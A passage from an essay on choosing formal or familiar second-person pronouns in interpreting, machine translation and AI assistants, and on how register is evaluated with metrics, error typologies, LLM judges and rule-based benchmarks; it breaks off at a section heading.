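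Sometimes the pronoun has no effect. In one test, 119 German and Dutch people aged 18 to 30 answered a market research questionnaire that addressed half of them as T and half as V. The pronoun didn't change their opinion of the four products, involvement with them or intention to buy them. The Dutch readers didn't respond to T any more warmly than the Germans did.

Together, these experiments suggest that an organisation writing to a stranger in Dutch loses little by using the wrong pronoun. The penalty would be closer to the 5 points in the earlier calculation than to the 20. A system that always chose *u*, the safe-looking form, would have served the recruiters slightly better but the charity slightly worse, so the type of message is a better basis for a default than a general rule to be polite.

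Choosing *u* can also change the meaning. In "You can't find good cheese in that shop", "you" usually means people in general. *Generalizing or personalizing* (de Hoop, Levshina and colleagues, 2025), a study of advertisements for services, explains that Dutch *je* easily takes this general meaning, while *jij* and *u* usually mean the reader. A system that replaced every *je* with *u* to make a text more formal could make a remark about shoppers in general seem to be about the reader.

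These results may not hold elsewhere. The experiments measured appreciation rather than offence, and participants judged invented organisations with which they had no history. The Dutch are also used to both pronouns from companies. A Hindi speaker who gets *tū* from a colleague has a history with that person, is not used to hearing the pronoun from colleagues, and would take it as an insult.

### Signals that never arrive

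Sometimes the sender wants to be rude. Hale quotes an example from the researchers Ian Mason and Miranda Stewart in which a daughter interprets for her Italian father. He tells her in Italian to tell the other man he's an idiot, and she says, "My father won't accept your offer." The other man learns the decision but not how angry the father is. The father understands enough to scold his daughter for the change, but somebody who relies on a translation app often couldn't detect one.

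Neither man asked the daughter to soften the insult, though her version might have saved the negotiation and some users would like an app that did the same. If the listener had heard the insult, he might have withdrawn the offer, apologised or lost his temper. Her translation took away his chance to choose.

Interpreters who soften crude language in court can change how judges see a case. Nakamura (2008), in *Impacts of Interpreters on Mock Judges*, analysed a mock trial in Japan about an injury, in which the victim's group used a lot of slang and foul language. The interpreters' omissions and other changes strongly affected the lay judges' impressions. A group that swore and threatened would look different to a judge who heard only civil sentences. This was a single staged trial, so it shows the danger but not how common it is.

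Tang describes a Japanese experiment by Mizuno that shows the opposite problem. One version of the interpretation adjusted the defendant's words to Japanese culture to convey remorse, and mock judges who heard it were more likely to believe that the defendant was sorry. Translators call this compensation, and it may have fairly conveyed what the defendant meant. But if the defendant wasn't sorry, the interpreter added remorse that wasn't there.

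#### In the clinic

Krystallidou, Remael and colleagues (2018) studied how interpreters change what patients tell doctors about their feelings. In medical consultations, they found 70 empathic opportunities, moments when a patient expresses an emotion, a difficulty or some progress that the doctor could respond to. The interpreter's version differed from the patient's in 26 of them. Interpreters weakened the emotion, left it out, turned it into a statement about a difficulty, or altered the difficulty itself. The doctors' replies also differed in content and in how much empathy they showed.

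To take an invented example, a patient who says "I'm terrified of the operation" might reach the doctor as "She has some worries about the operation". The medical facts are all there, but a busy doctor will probably move on without addressing her fear. The study was exploratory and only observed real consultations, so it can't show how each doctor would have answered the patient's own words. It was also about emotion, which is related to politeness but not the same. But both depend on how a sentence is phrased, and interpreters who concentrate on the facts lose them in the same way.

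Some interpreters deliberately soften what clinicians say. In *Invisible labour*, a study of interpreters in British maternity care, one interpreter described choosing words or a tone that would let the patient understand without feeling offended. But a patient protected in this way won't find out that the doctor was abrupt, and may have less reason to ask for a different doctor.

In Hale's data from Australian courts, interpreters tended to make Spanish testimony more formal in English and the court's English less formal in Spanish. Each side therefore had a mistaken idea of how formally the other was speaking.

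#### Polite agreement

Mistaking politeness for agreement is more serious. Hale reports research on Aboriginal witnesses in Australia, many of whom come from communities where questioning people is impolite. They may agree with whatever a lawyer suggests, out of respect for authority or a wish to please. Linguists call this gratuitous concurrence. Even when an interpreter or a machine translates such a "yes" accurately, the court can end up with a false confession.

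*Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* describes "nodding syndrome", in which patients nod during a test although they haven't understood, often because they are embarrassed. It can occur when the interpreter hasn't worked out the patient's register, and it is more common with interpreters who are inexperienced or simplify the test too much. An AI system that put every question into the most formal version of a language might also get nods from people who haven't understood. For example, a Javanese listener who mainly speaks *ngoko* could have real trouble following it.

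A judge who takes deference for a confession may send somebody to prison, so signals of this kind are the best reason for flags.

### Who chose the word?

The jurors in these experiments knew they were listening to an interpreter, and they still credited or blamed the witness for the interpreter's style. Tang tested this under Taiwan's new trial system, in which six citizens decide serious cases with three professional judges. Her participants heard a recording of a mock trial with a foreign defendant. One group heard the interpreter speak with added hedges and hesitations, and the other heard a version without them. The first group found the defendant less trustworthy and less convincing, and suggested a longer sentence on average.

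She then asked the participants about the interpreter, and both groups were generally satisfied. Those who had heard the confident version praised the interpreter for being neutral, which they thought suited a courtroom. Those who had heard the hesitant version praised the interpreter for faithfully conveying the defendant's emotions. Neither group understood the defendant's language, so each took the style it heard as a sign of good interpreting. This was a master's thesis with a single mock case, but the interviews illustrate how hard it is to notice a change of style from the translation alone.

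In maternity clinics, patients can blame the interpreter. Some patients in *Invisible labour* got angry with her because she was the one who said the words to them. It was easier to shout at her than at the hospital, and she was the only person in the room they could understand.

The recipient of an email may see no interpreter. If a client in Lyon gets a message in French that wrongly uses *tu* above the sender's name, the client will probably treat the *tu* as the sender's choice, as the jurors did. Berk-Seligson observed that court staff think of the interpreter as a machine that simply converts one language into another. People who think of translation this way have no reason to suspect that a machine added the *tu*.

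If the sender added a line such as "Translated from English by software", a sensible reader would discount an odd pronoun, but would also discount the correct ones. Suppose the client in Lyon and the English sender have been friendly for a year, and the sender tells the app to switch to *tu*. The client may mistake this invitation for a glitch and keep writing *vous*. Similarly, if a manager deliberately turns formal, the employee may blame the app and miss the warning.

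The sender can avoid this by stating anything important explicitly, since explicit statements survive translation better than pronouns do. "I hope we can say *tu* now" is clear even to someone who distrusts the software. An app could suggest such a sentence whenever a user changes the setting partway through a correspondence. The sentence takes a few seconds to read and lets the recipient tell that the sender chose the new form, which the grammar alone doesn't show.

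### Where to spend the user's attention

The evidence of serious harm is strongest where a stranger with power judges someone through a translation. Jurors' ratings and suggested sentences changed with the interpreter's style, and an asylum officer reading a machine translation of an interview relies on the English just as a juror who doesn't know Spanish does. The person being judged usually can't check the translation. In these settings, a system should keep the original beside the translation and flag anything about the speaker's manner that could affect their credibility, even if most of the flags turn out to be unnecessary. Any question to the witness about which form they meant should come from the officer or attorney.

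For a company's newsletters, advertisements and routine emails, the Dutch results support choosing a form without commenting on it, or following a house style that somebody sets once. The company could also test its own readers by addressing half its customers as *u* and half as *je*, and comparing the replies.

The harm from a wrong form is harder to estimate in private messages between people who know each other, because none of the experiments above gave the reader a history with the sender. That history can make a single pronoun matter more, because a change from the usual form looks deliberate. It can also make a mistake easier to repair. A sister who gets *vous* from her brother will laugh or ask him what is wrong, and he can explain that the app made a mistake. A new father-in-law may remember the mistake without mentioning it, so the sender may never get the chance to explain.

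## How an assistant should address its own users

When an assistant answers its own user in French, it is the speaker and has to choose between *tu* and *vous* itself, whereas the speaker in an email it drafts is the person who sends it.

### Why the usual guides fail

People choose a form of address by comparing themselves with the listener, but an assistant has few of the traits they compare. Vietnamese speakers choose between *anh* and *ông* partly by how much older the man is than they are, and a language model has no age. It also has no rank and shares no family, school or profession with anyone, so neither of Brown and Gilman's two dimensions, power and solidarity, determines which form it should use.

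The user is a stranger and often a paying customer, which calls for the polite form. But the conversation takes place in a chat window, where people mostly write to friends, and the user may be describing a divorce, both of which favor the familiar form. The relationship can also last. In *KI kommt in der Liebe an* (2026), a survey published by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 26% of chatbot users said the AI sometimes felt like a *digitale Bezugsperson*, roughly a digital version of somebody they are close to and rely on.

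When two people become close, the older or more senior one normally proposes the familiar form. An assistant is never the senior one, so the offer should come from the user. In German, a switch to *du* is normally permanent, and returning to *Sie* with a friend would suggest a quarrel. An assistant without memory may go back to *Sie* every time the user opens a new chat. Most users will attribute this to the software, but the assistant still has good reason to keep to one form once the user has settled on it.

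If a user asks the assistant to play a psychologist or an old school friend, the role implies an age and a relationship to the user, and the assistant can use the pronoun that fits the role until the role-play ends.

### What experiments with chatbots found

The most direct test took place in Switzerland in 2019. In *The Terms of "You(s)"*, Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022) showed a health insurer's chatbot, Mia, to 136 French-speaking and 148 German-speaking adults. Mia addressed half of each group as *tu* or *du* and the other half as *vous* or *Sie*, in otherwise identical text. Participants clicked through the opening turns of a scripted conversation, then rated the chatbot on eleven measures, including trust, usefulness and how likely they were to recommend it.

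French speakers rated their preferred form of address at 7.18 on average, on a scale from 1 (familiar) to 11 (polite), and German speakers at 4.72. But the pronoun Mia used had no significant overall effect on her ratings, and she did not score higher when it matched the language group's preference.

Ollier and colleagues found a complicated pattern by language, age and gender together on nine of the eleven measures. The table shows how participants' likelihood of recommending Mia, on a ten-point scale, changed with every ten years of age.

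| Participants | Mia used the familiar form | Mia used the polite form |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −0.67 | +0.68 |
| French-speaking men | +0.06 | −0.55 |
| German-speaking women | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| German-speaking men | −0.69 | +0.21 |

A German-speaking man of 65 addressed as *du* would score Mia nearly three points lower than a man of 25. Among French speakers, older women rated Mia higher with *vous*, while older men rated her lower.

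These figures need caution. Dividing 284 people by pronoun, language and gender leaves about 35 in each group, and there is no obvious reason why ageing should turn French-speaking men against *vous* and French-speaking women towards it. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only French-speaking women showed a reliable difference between the two pronouns, and only in how likely they were to recommend Mia. The whole session, including the survey, took under six minutes on average, so it does not show how people would respond to a pronoun they heard daily for a year.

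Ollier and colleagues conclude that designers should personalise a chatbot's language to its users' profiles. I think age and gender are a poor basis for doing so. A man who found out that the chatbot called him *tu* because he was male and 60 could fairly object that nobody had asked him which form he preferred. Because the average effect is so small, a designer loses very little by using the form the user asks for.

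#### Asking to speak casually

장 and 서 (2023), in *AI 어시스턴트의 반말 구사 요청의 언어적 표현의 차이에 대한 사용자 경험 연구*, tested ways for a Korean-speaking assistant to switch from polite speech to *banmal*, the casual style. They imagined an assistant that has grown fairly close to its user over many conversations. In their four prototypes, the assistant either asked for permission or announced the change, in either polite or casual speech. The polite question might be *Mal pyeonhage haedo doelkkayo?* ("May I speak casually?").

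Participants rated the polite question best. Men rated a polite announcement and a casual question about the same. Women rated a casual request the same whether it was a question or an announcement. 장 and 서 conclude that an assistant represents a service provider and its users are customers, so it should use polite speech where it can. The participants had no real history with the assistant, and people who had talked to it for months might accept a casual request more readily.

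Another Korean experiment suggests that closeness does matter. In *공손한 에이전트는 언제나 좋은가?* ("Are polite agents always good?"), 박주연 and 박주학 varied how close users felt to an agent and whether its messages were considerate of them. Considerate messages generally got better ratings, but users who felt close to the agent minded less if it failed to show approval of them, and they rated a direct request above an indirect one. The experiment was about tact, not speech levels, but it casts doubt on whether a style that suits a first conversation will still suit the user after many more.

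### Six policies

An assistant can use the polite form with everyone. Few people take offence at courtesy from a stranger, and in the Swiss experiment German speakers' ratings of *Sie* hardly changed with age. But the polite form can sound stiff, particularly with children. This policy is easy in Korean because the everyday polite style, *haeyo*, falls between the ceremonial and casual styles, whereas French has nothing between *tu* and *vous*. The assistant also needs to know what native speakers consider polite. In Stockholm, always using *ni* would seem odd or condescending.

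An assistant could always use the familiar form. Kretzenbacher and Hensel-Börner report in *Pronominal Address in German Sales Talk* (2024) that more and more firms in German-speaking countries address customers as *du*. The familiar form suits chat and avoids a tone that younger users associate with bureaucracy. But French speakers in Switzerland said they preferred *vous*, and Hindi has two familiar forms, *tum*, which may be acceptable, and *tū*, which may insult. A familiar form can also suggest a friendship that the company profits from and the user never agreed to. That matters more if a quarter of users already feel attached to the software.

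**Mirroring the user** sounds like the most respectful policy, since the user sets the tone. In German, though, it would have almost the same result as the previous policy. According to a survey reported in Bitkom's *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024), 99% of Germans who have used AI say *du* to it, so a user's *du* is weak evidence of how that person wants to be addressed. Some may expect *Sie* in return, which would recreate the one-way rule that Brown and Gilman described, with the user as the nobleman and the assistant as the servant. Some users would find this comfortable and others embarrassing.

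Plain endings in a Korean or Japanese request are just as hard to interpret, because people type notes and search terms in the plain style without meaning to be intimate. A chatbot's style may also influence the user's. *Mind the Style* (2026) calls it unclear whether people adjust their language to a chatbot's in short, tightly limited tasks. If they do, an assistant that mirrors its users' style could partly be copying its own.

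Mirroring is safer for regional varieties. In *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries*, Capdevila, Villa Turek and colleagues (2025) argue against using one neutral Spanish for all of Latin America. They want models to infer a user's variety from the user's writing and data such as location, and they propose at least five versions of Spanish. Their argument is partly commercial, since they expect local versions to attract more daily users, and their evidence is linguistic comparisons rather than a trial with users. Still, someone who writes *tenés* ("you have") almost certainly uses *vos*, and an assistant that replies with *tú* sounds foreign to them. The writing is better evidence than the location, because an Argentine on holiday in Madrid still says *vos*. The assistant can't infer from either whether that person would like *usted*.

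**An assistant can follow the operator's brand.** The operator, the company that builds a product on a model, such as a bank or a carmaker, can have the assistant address customers the way its letters and staff do, and customers know whom to complain to. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Korean university KAIST and BMW, treats the wrong speech level in a car as a critical flaw that can damage a premium brand. But a brand's interest is not always the user's. An elderly customer who dislikes the informal German *du* has little reason to care that the marketing department chose it, so the assistant should change how it addresses users when they ask.

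An assistant should ask users once which form of address they prefer and remember the answer, which is more reliable than any guess and can be used in every later conversation. The question would annoy somebody who wants a single fact and will never come back, and the laboratories' rules on clarifying questions would hardly favour asking in that case. The assistant also has to choose a form of address for the question itself. Ollier and colleagues used *Sie* when they asked German speakers which form they preferred, and the Korean result suggests that the polite form is the right one to ask in. On a shared family tablet, the assistant would have to know who was typing before it could use the answer.

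An assistant can avoid choosing between formal and informal "you" by leaving the pronoun out. In German, it can write *Bitte die Rechnung hochladen* ("Please upload the invoice"), which uses an infinitive and addresses nobody directly. Users may like this. In *Chatbots language design* (2021), a study of an English-speaking tourist-information chatbot, participants preferred answers with fewer second-person pronouns, and one said that "you" felt personal "in a pressuring type of way". Sentences like "if you…, you can…" were also associated with lower credibility. Leaving out the pronoun works for instructions and facts, but not for personal questions, such as how the user's mother is doing. After a week, the user would probably notice the avoidance. The method hardly works in Korean and Japanese, where verb endings show the speech style even in sentences without "you".

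A general assistant should probably start with the form a courteous stranger would use in the user's language and region, switch as soon as the user asks, and remember the switch. A clear hint can replace a request. If a French user writes *tu peux me tutoyer* ("you can say *tu* to me"), the assistant can switch to *tu*, but a user who merely calls the assistant *tu* may not want to be called *tu* in return.

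### What current assistants do

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the forms that leading assistants use by default in French, German, Spanish, Hindi, Korean and Japanese. Mukherjee and colleagues' Hindi figures cover people a model writes about, so they don't measure how it addresses the reader.

There is more evidence on Korean than on any other language. Jeong and colleagues describe *haeyo* as a frequent default for AI assistants, though they did not count how often assistants use it. They tested whether models keep to an assigned level, which was the deferential *hapsyo*, the polite *haeyo* or the casual *hae*. Eleven models, six of them from Korean developers, answered questions that a driver might ask about the car or the route. An answer failed if even one sentence was at the wrong level. The models were generally polite but often mixed *hapsyo* and *haeyo*.

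That is a strict standard, because Korean speakers themselves alternate between the two polite levels with the same listener. Jeong and colleagues note that *hapsyo* suits greetings and safety alerts, while *haeyo* suits routine help with navigation or music. An assistant that said "Turn left in 200 metres" in *haeyo* and "Brake failure, stop the car" in *hapsyo* would be using Korean well, if the carmaker had asked for this and the level changed with the urgency. The models in the test changed level within one answer without such a reason.

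*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models everyday Bangladeshi situations and asked them to choose the right Bangla "you" from the formal *apni*, the neutral *tumi* and the intimate *tui*. The models often chose a form that was too formal, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one or the setting was casual. They also had trouble recognising when two forms were both acceptable. The speakers in these situations were people, so the test doesn't show how models address their own users. It does suggest that models will be formal by default, even where a Bangladeshi would find it distant.

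### What OpenAI has said about local tone

English-speaking developers can easily overlook the question of how an assistant should address users in other languages. OpenAI's help pages describe its models as optimised for English though trained on many languages, and an English instruction to "be warm" does not specify whether to use "du" or "Sie" in German.

After a tour of 25 cities, OpenAI said it wanted to make its models easier to steer towards local cultures and contexts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to improve ChatGPT's performance in languages other than English*. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) limits how far the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, may adapt. A local version may differ in language and tone, but it has to give users the same facts with the same balance. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must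 tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

A choice between *du* and *Sie* falls on the permitted side of that line. *Du hast dich verrechnet* and *Sie haben sich verrechnet* both mean "You've made a mistake in the sum." The line is harder to draw when politeness affects the rest of the sentence. *Vielleicht könnten Sie die Summe noch einmal prüfen* ("Perhaps you could check the total again") is more tactful, but a user could read it and still believe that the total was right. If a local version made all its corrections this way, its tone would change the substance. OpenAI's rule would be easier to apply if the test were whether users of the blunt version and the tactful one would end up believing the same thing.

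OpenAI is piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with the local curriculum and teaching methods. Estonian has a familiar "you", *sina*, and a polite one, *teie*, so the pilot needs a policy on which to use, but OpenAI's account of the pilot doesn't mention one. A school could reasonably want ChatGPT to use *sina* with twelve-year-olds, while a university might prefer to let its students decide.

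### A letter to the landlord

Suppose a user in Cologne writes *Hey, kannst du mir helfen? Meine Heizung geht seit Montag nicht, ich muss meinem Vermieter schreiben.* ("Hey, can you help me? My heating has been off since Monday and I need to write to my landlord.") The assistant has used *du* with this user for weeks, at the user's request. A good reply could be:

> Klar! Hier ist ein Entwurf. Setz noch deine Adresse ein.
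>
> Sehr geehrter Herr Brandt,
> seit Montag funktioniert die Heizung in meiner Wohnung nicht. Bitte lassen Sie sie bis Freitag reparieren.

Translated into English, the assistant's message is "Sure! Here's a draft. Just add your address", and the letter reads "Dear Mr Brandt, The heating in my flat has not worked since Monday. Please have it repaired by Friday." The assistant uses the familiar *setz* and *deine* for the user and the polite *Sie* for Mr Brandt.

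The two choices are separate because the speakers and listeners differ. The assistant speaks to the user in the opening lines, but in the letter the user speaks to the landlord in words the assistant supplies. The user's *du* is evidence only about the first relationship. The word *Vermieter* (landlord) is evidence about the second, since German tenants usually say *Sie* to a landlord. If the user had written "my landlord Thomas, he lives upstairs and we play football together", *du* would probably be right in both places.

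An assistant's memory can lead it to confuse how it should address the user with how the user should address others. If it has stored "prefers informal German", it may use *du* for Mr Brandt in a tenant's message demanding a repair. The note should read "wants the assistant to say *du*". An operator's setting can cause the opposite mistake. A bank's assistant may say *Sie* to every customer, but it should still use *du* when a customer asks for help with a message to a sister about a shared account.

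The user may later paste in Mr Brandt's reply and ask what it means. The reply will address the user as *Sie*, but the assistant should keep using *du* while explaining it. If Mr Brandt signs off with "Thomas" and a *du*, the assistant can point that out, because he has offered the user a new form of address and the next letter should either accept it or politely keep to *Sie*.

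## How to evaluate a choice that has no single right answer

Most methods for scoring translations assume that a sentence has one correct version. That is roughly true of the tenant's letter to Mr Brandt, since nearly any German would use *Sie* in it. But many messages have more than one acceptable version, and a developer who scores them as if they had only one will reward the wrong systems.

### One model answer

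Suppose a test asks AI systems to translate "Could you send me the file by tomorrow?" into German. A program compares each system's output with a human translator's reference, *Könnten Sie mir die Datei bis morgen schicken?* One system writes *Könntest du mir die Datei bis morgen schicken?*, which is equally good German and the better translation if the recipient is a friend. Another writes *Könnten Sie mir die Datei bis morgen löschen?*, which asks the recipient to delete the file.

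BLEU, which measures the wording a translation shares with a reference, gives the *du* version 73 points out of 100 and the wrong translation, a request to delete the file, 75. The *du* version scores lower because changing the pronoun also changes the verb ending, so it differs from the reference in two words, while the wrong translation differs in only one.

Newer metrics, which use neural networks, would probably catch the deleted file but still handle register poorly. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, found that automatic metrics mostly agreed with human judgment but were not good at detecting register problems, which were much more obvious in translations out of English. This fits the results of Merx and colleagues, in which metric scores fell as adaptedness rose.

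If a test accepts either of two German references, one with the informal *du* and one with the formal *Sie*, a letter that switches between the forms halfway through will still match one of the references in every sentence. The references also don't show which form suits the recipient.

Another approach is to compare two translations directly, without a reference. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) compares a system's translations of 70 Japanese and English passages with those of 20 fixed systems, and a large language model acts as the judge, picking the better translation in each pair. This separates good systems much more clearly than the metric COMET does. The top six systems scored between 8.8 and 9.9 on a ten-point scale, while COMET put them all between 0.87 and 0.89 out of 1. But a judge that has to choose between *du* and *Sie* without knowing who the recipient is will still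 pick one, and its preference will look like a difference in quality.

### Counting errors

Professional evaluators often mark errors instead. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, set out a framework that has become the translation industry's standard. It began as a list of 114 error types, from which each client chooses the ones that matter for a job. An annotator marks the faulty words, picks an error type and rates its severity, and the marks add up to a score.

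Lists of translation errors include register, but not always in the same category. The translation company LILT lists "language register" under style and has a separate category for audience appropriateness, so an evaluator could reasonably file a wrong *tu* under either. The *English List of Error Categories* (2023) from NAATI, Australia's accreditation body for translators, defines inappropriate register as language that "a native speaker" considers unsuitable for the context, a definition that works only when native speakers agree.

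If a client requests a Korean translation of an English text without naming a speech level, one reasonable reviewer may find the result very good and another may find it inadequate. Lommel and colleagues use this example to illustrate the problem, and propose writing a specification that sets out the translation's requirements and counting only departures from it as errors. W3C's *MQM Terminology* gives a specific audience as one typical requirement. Evaluators can therefore count every *hapsyo* ending as an error if a carmaker specifies *haeyo*, but they have no basis for counting either form as an error without a specified speech level.

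Counting errors works well when someone has set the register in advance, but much less well for a translation app, because the person sending an email has rarely specified one.

A score based on errors also leaves out whether the system had enough information to choose correctly. An evaluator who marks a wrong *tu* records the same error whether the English began "Dear Professor" or gave no clue. Lommel and colleagues state that MQM identifies problems without assigning blame. They add that a translator who notices a problem but lacks the information to fix it should tell the client. An error score gives no credit for such a flag. It may even subtract points, because the category "addition" covers any information that is not in the source, and Briakou and colleagues' annotators sometimes used it for commentary.

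Repeated errors are also hard to count. A translator who picks the wrong speech level in Korean makes one bad decision, but it shows at the end of nearly every sentence, so an evaluator could count it as one error or as one for each sentence affected.

Evaluators also struggle when their list of error types was built for other languages. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) checked experienced annotators' work on machine-translated customer service emails. In Korean, 59.4% of the annotations had the wrong error type or marked an error unnecessarily, compared with 7.2% in Traditional Chinese. The general list had no category for particles, the small words that Korean attaches to nouns, so annotators often recorded particle errors as preposition errors. The study did not look at honorifics separately,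 but it shows that error totals can be based on categories that don't fit the language.

Researchers now often use an LLM judge to mark translation errors. *M-MAD* (2024) reproduces a widely used prompt for this. The prompt includes the source and the translation but no information about who is speaking to whom, so even a judge with perfect German could not tell from it whether *du* was a mistake. It also counts "purely subjective opinions about the translation" as minor errors.

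### Checklists for a conversation

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, gave the judge the missing information. They took lines from film and television subtitles for all six pairs of Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, and used each line in both directions. Removing offensive material left 5,624 scenarios.

For each scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro read up to fifteen preceding lines and two following ones, described the setting and the speakers' relationship, and wrote a checklist of yes/no questions. A checklist had 16 questions on average, in three groups:

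- About three questions covered meaning, such as whether the facts, names and quantities were right.
- About six covered pragmatic function, meaning whether a refusal still worked as a refusal, with the same tone, and sounded natural.
- About seven covered social fit, including register, honorifics and tact.

Ten systems translated the lines, and a smaller model played the recipient and replied. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each translation by answering the checklist, and the score was the share of questions answered "yes". Gemini 3.1 Pro's own translations averaged 90%, and those of Tiny Aya, a small open model, averaged 44%.

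Every system did best on meaning, worse on function and worst on social fit. The table shows average pass rates across the ten systems, calculated over groups of similar questions.

| Questions about | Into Korean | Into Indonesian | Into Bengali | Into Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| Pragmatic function | 66.8% | 75.1% | 71.7% | 56.8% |
| Social fit | 55.6% | 66.0% | 67.9% | 51.4% |

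Some of this decline probably comes from the judge. Eleven native speakers answered a sample of the same questions and agreed with the judge 75.4% of the time. When Haznitrama and Oh applied the speakers' answers to the whole dataset, the Korean score rose from 61% to 80%, and the Bengali and Indonesian scores rose by 12 and 14 points. The corrections were larger for function and social fit than for meaning, so the real gap between them is probably narrower than in the table. The native speakers may have been too lenient, though, because they didn't see the source and couldn't tell what the translation had lost.

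Three of the ten systems, including Google Translate, received only the text, while the language models also received the context. That made the social questions harder for those three, but the language models' performance declined in the same order.

#### Good scores, bad manners

Checklist results differed most from standard metric scores for strong systems. Haznitrama and Oh scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations with four metrics. Of the quarter that each metric rated highest, 10.3% to 12.2% met no more than 60% of their checklist. Of the quarter that each rated lowest, 62.0% to 69.6% met at least 90%, so using such a metric to reject bad translations would mostly reject good ones.

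In one failure, a superior speaks sarcastically to a subordinate in Bengali, but the Korean translation has polite endings, so it sounds like a sincere question and the pressure on the subordinate disappears. Another translation, from Korean into Arabic, turned casual talk between friends into formal written Arabic and made a female speaker male. Two MQM-style metrics found no errors in either translation.

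The checklists can also count one error many times. Google Translate accurately translated an Indonesian line about not being able to change the past into Korean, but used the deferential ending *-seumnida*, which was too cold for the scene. The translation met only 2 of the 23 criteria on its checklist. An accurate translation can hardly have 21 separate faults, so many of the criteria must have tested the same ending or its effects.

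#### A richer brief

Haznitrama and Oh also tested how much the translation brief mattered. They gave seven models about 1,090 difficult scenarios each, with four briefs.

| Brief | All four languages | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Translate directly, no context | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| Translate directly, with the context | 40.3% | 35.8% |
| Context, purpose, audience and tone | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| The same aims, with notes on the two cultures | 51.3% | 52.4% |

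The jump from 40.3% to 49.0% is weaker support for briefs than it appears. The two direct briefs told the model to translate literally and not to adapt tone or register, so part of the gain came from removing that instruction. The cultural notes also went to the model that wrote the checklists, so a system given those notes had some information about what the judge would look for.

The cultural notes didn't help every model. With them, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, while the smaller Qwen3.5 Flash fell from 44.8% to 41.9%. These results support Haznitrama and Oh's decision to treat the brief as part of the system under test, because a score for "Gemini on Korean" means little without the instructions Gemini received.

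### Can the judge tell the difference?

An LLM judge can be wrong for reasons unrelated to politeness. Haznitrama and Oh reversed some checklist questions so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6%, which suggests that its answers had depended more on the wording of the questions than on the translations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by only 6 points, which is one reason they chose it as the judge.

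Jeong and colleagues tested Korean in-car assistants and compared LLM judges with human annotators on whether an assistant's answer had kept to its assigned speech level. Average agreement across eight judge models was only 0.69, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.81 for the casual *hae*, 0.71 for the everyday polite *haeyo*, and 0.56 for the deferential *hapsyo*.

*Haeyo* and *hapsyo* are easy to confuse because both are polite and sentences in the two levels can differ only in their last syllables. "Please turn left" is *Jwahoejeonhaseyo* in *haeyo* and *Jwahoejeonhasipsio* in *hapsyo*. Both use the same verb and honour the driver with *-si-*, which merges into the ending in *haseyo*. A judge that mainly checks whether a sentence sounds respectful will accept both. The models under test mixed up these two levels when they wrote, so a similar model used as a judge may miss the mistakes for the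 same reason the models made them.

Jeong and colleagues added a simple program that splits the answer into sentences and checks how each one ends. The typical ending for *haeyo* is *-yo*, and typical endings for *hapsyo* are *-da*, *-kka* and *-o*. If any ending doesn't fit the assigned level, the answer fails. Otherwise it goes to the LLM judge. The program can't classify every sentence correctly because *-da* and *-kka* also occur in plain speech. For example, deferential *gamnida* and plain *ganda* both mean "goes" and end in *-da*.

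With the rule, average agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and agreement on *hapsyo* from 0.56 to 0.97. The test used only about 250 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gain is too large to be an accident. The gain also makes sense, since looking up a verb ending is a task well suited to a program.

The rule shows whether an assistant used the level it was told to use, but not whether that level was right for the driver. A program could check for *tu* and *vous* in a similar way, but Persian *taarof* has no fixed markers, so checking it would still require a judge that understands the situation.

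### Rules written for one sentence

A judge can also do better if somebody tells it what to look for. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from 3,456 examples that current systems fail to translate correctly, covering 109 languages. For each example, the contributor writes the source, a correct translation and one or more verification rules, each describing a specific mistake. An example qualifies only if at least eight of the ten systems on the submission site break a rule and the human translation passes them all. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the example is fair.

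In one Korean example, an apple seller calls an elderly customer *halmeoni* ("grandmother"), a courteous way to address an old woman one doesn't know. Most systems translated it as "Grandma", which in English makes the customer sound like a relative. The verification rule accepts "ma'am", any other form that is natural in context, or no form of address at all. It rejects only translations that imply a family tie.

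This rule is a good model for testing politeness because it excludes one mistake and otherwise leaves the translator free to choose. Scoring against a reference translation would penalise every solution but one.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing every rule on 42% of them, according to Qwen 3.7 Plus. Without the rules, Qwen scored Gemini's translations 87 out of 100 and the human ones 82. Rankings based on the rules matched human evaluators' rankings far more closely (a correlation of 0.91) than those from general LLM judges (0.35) or automatic metrics (0.16). The contributors chose sentences that machines get wrong, so the 42% doesn't show how often Gemini fails on ordinary text.

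Most of the failures happened because the models didn't recognise the difficulty. Any of them could write "ma'am", but they didn't see that "Grandma" would be a problem. The average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8% when the researchers showed the models the rules before translation, but only to 13.0% when the models wrote their own rules first. This is also a reason to be wary of checklists written by a model, as in Haznitrama and Oh's study. Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark sometimes submitted rules written by language models, and reviewers typically rejected them as too generic or as missing the main difficulty.

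Rules written by people have their own weakness, because the writer decides what matters. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 people who knew both languages rate a sample of translations before and after seeing the rules. Their scores for the human translations rose from 81 to 91, while their scores for Gemini's fell from 77 to 68. The rules may have helped them notice real mistakes they had missed, or persuaded them to care about mistakes they had been willing to forgive. The client in Lyon reads an email without a list of rules, so a test of politeness also needs readers who haven't seen the rules.

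### When native speakers disagree

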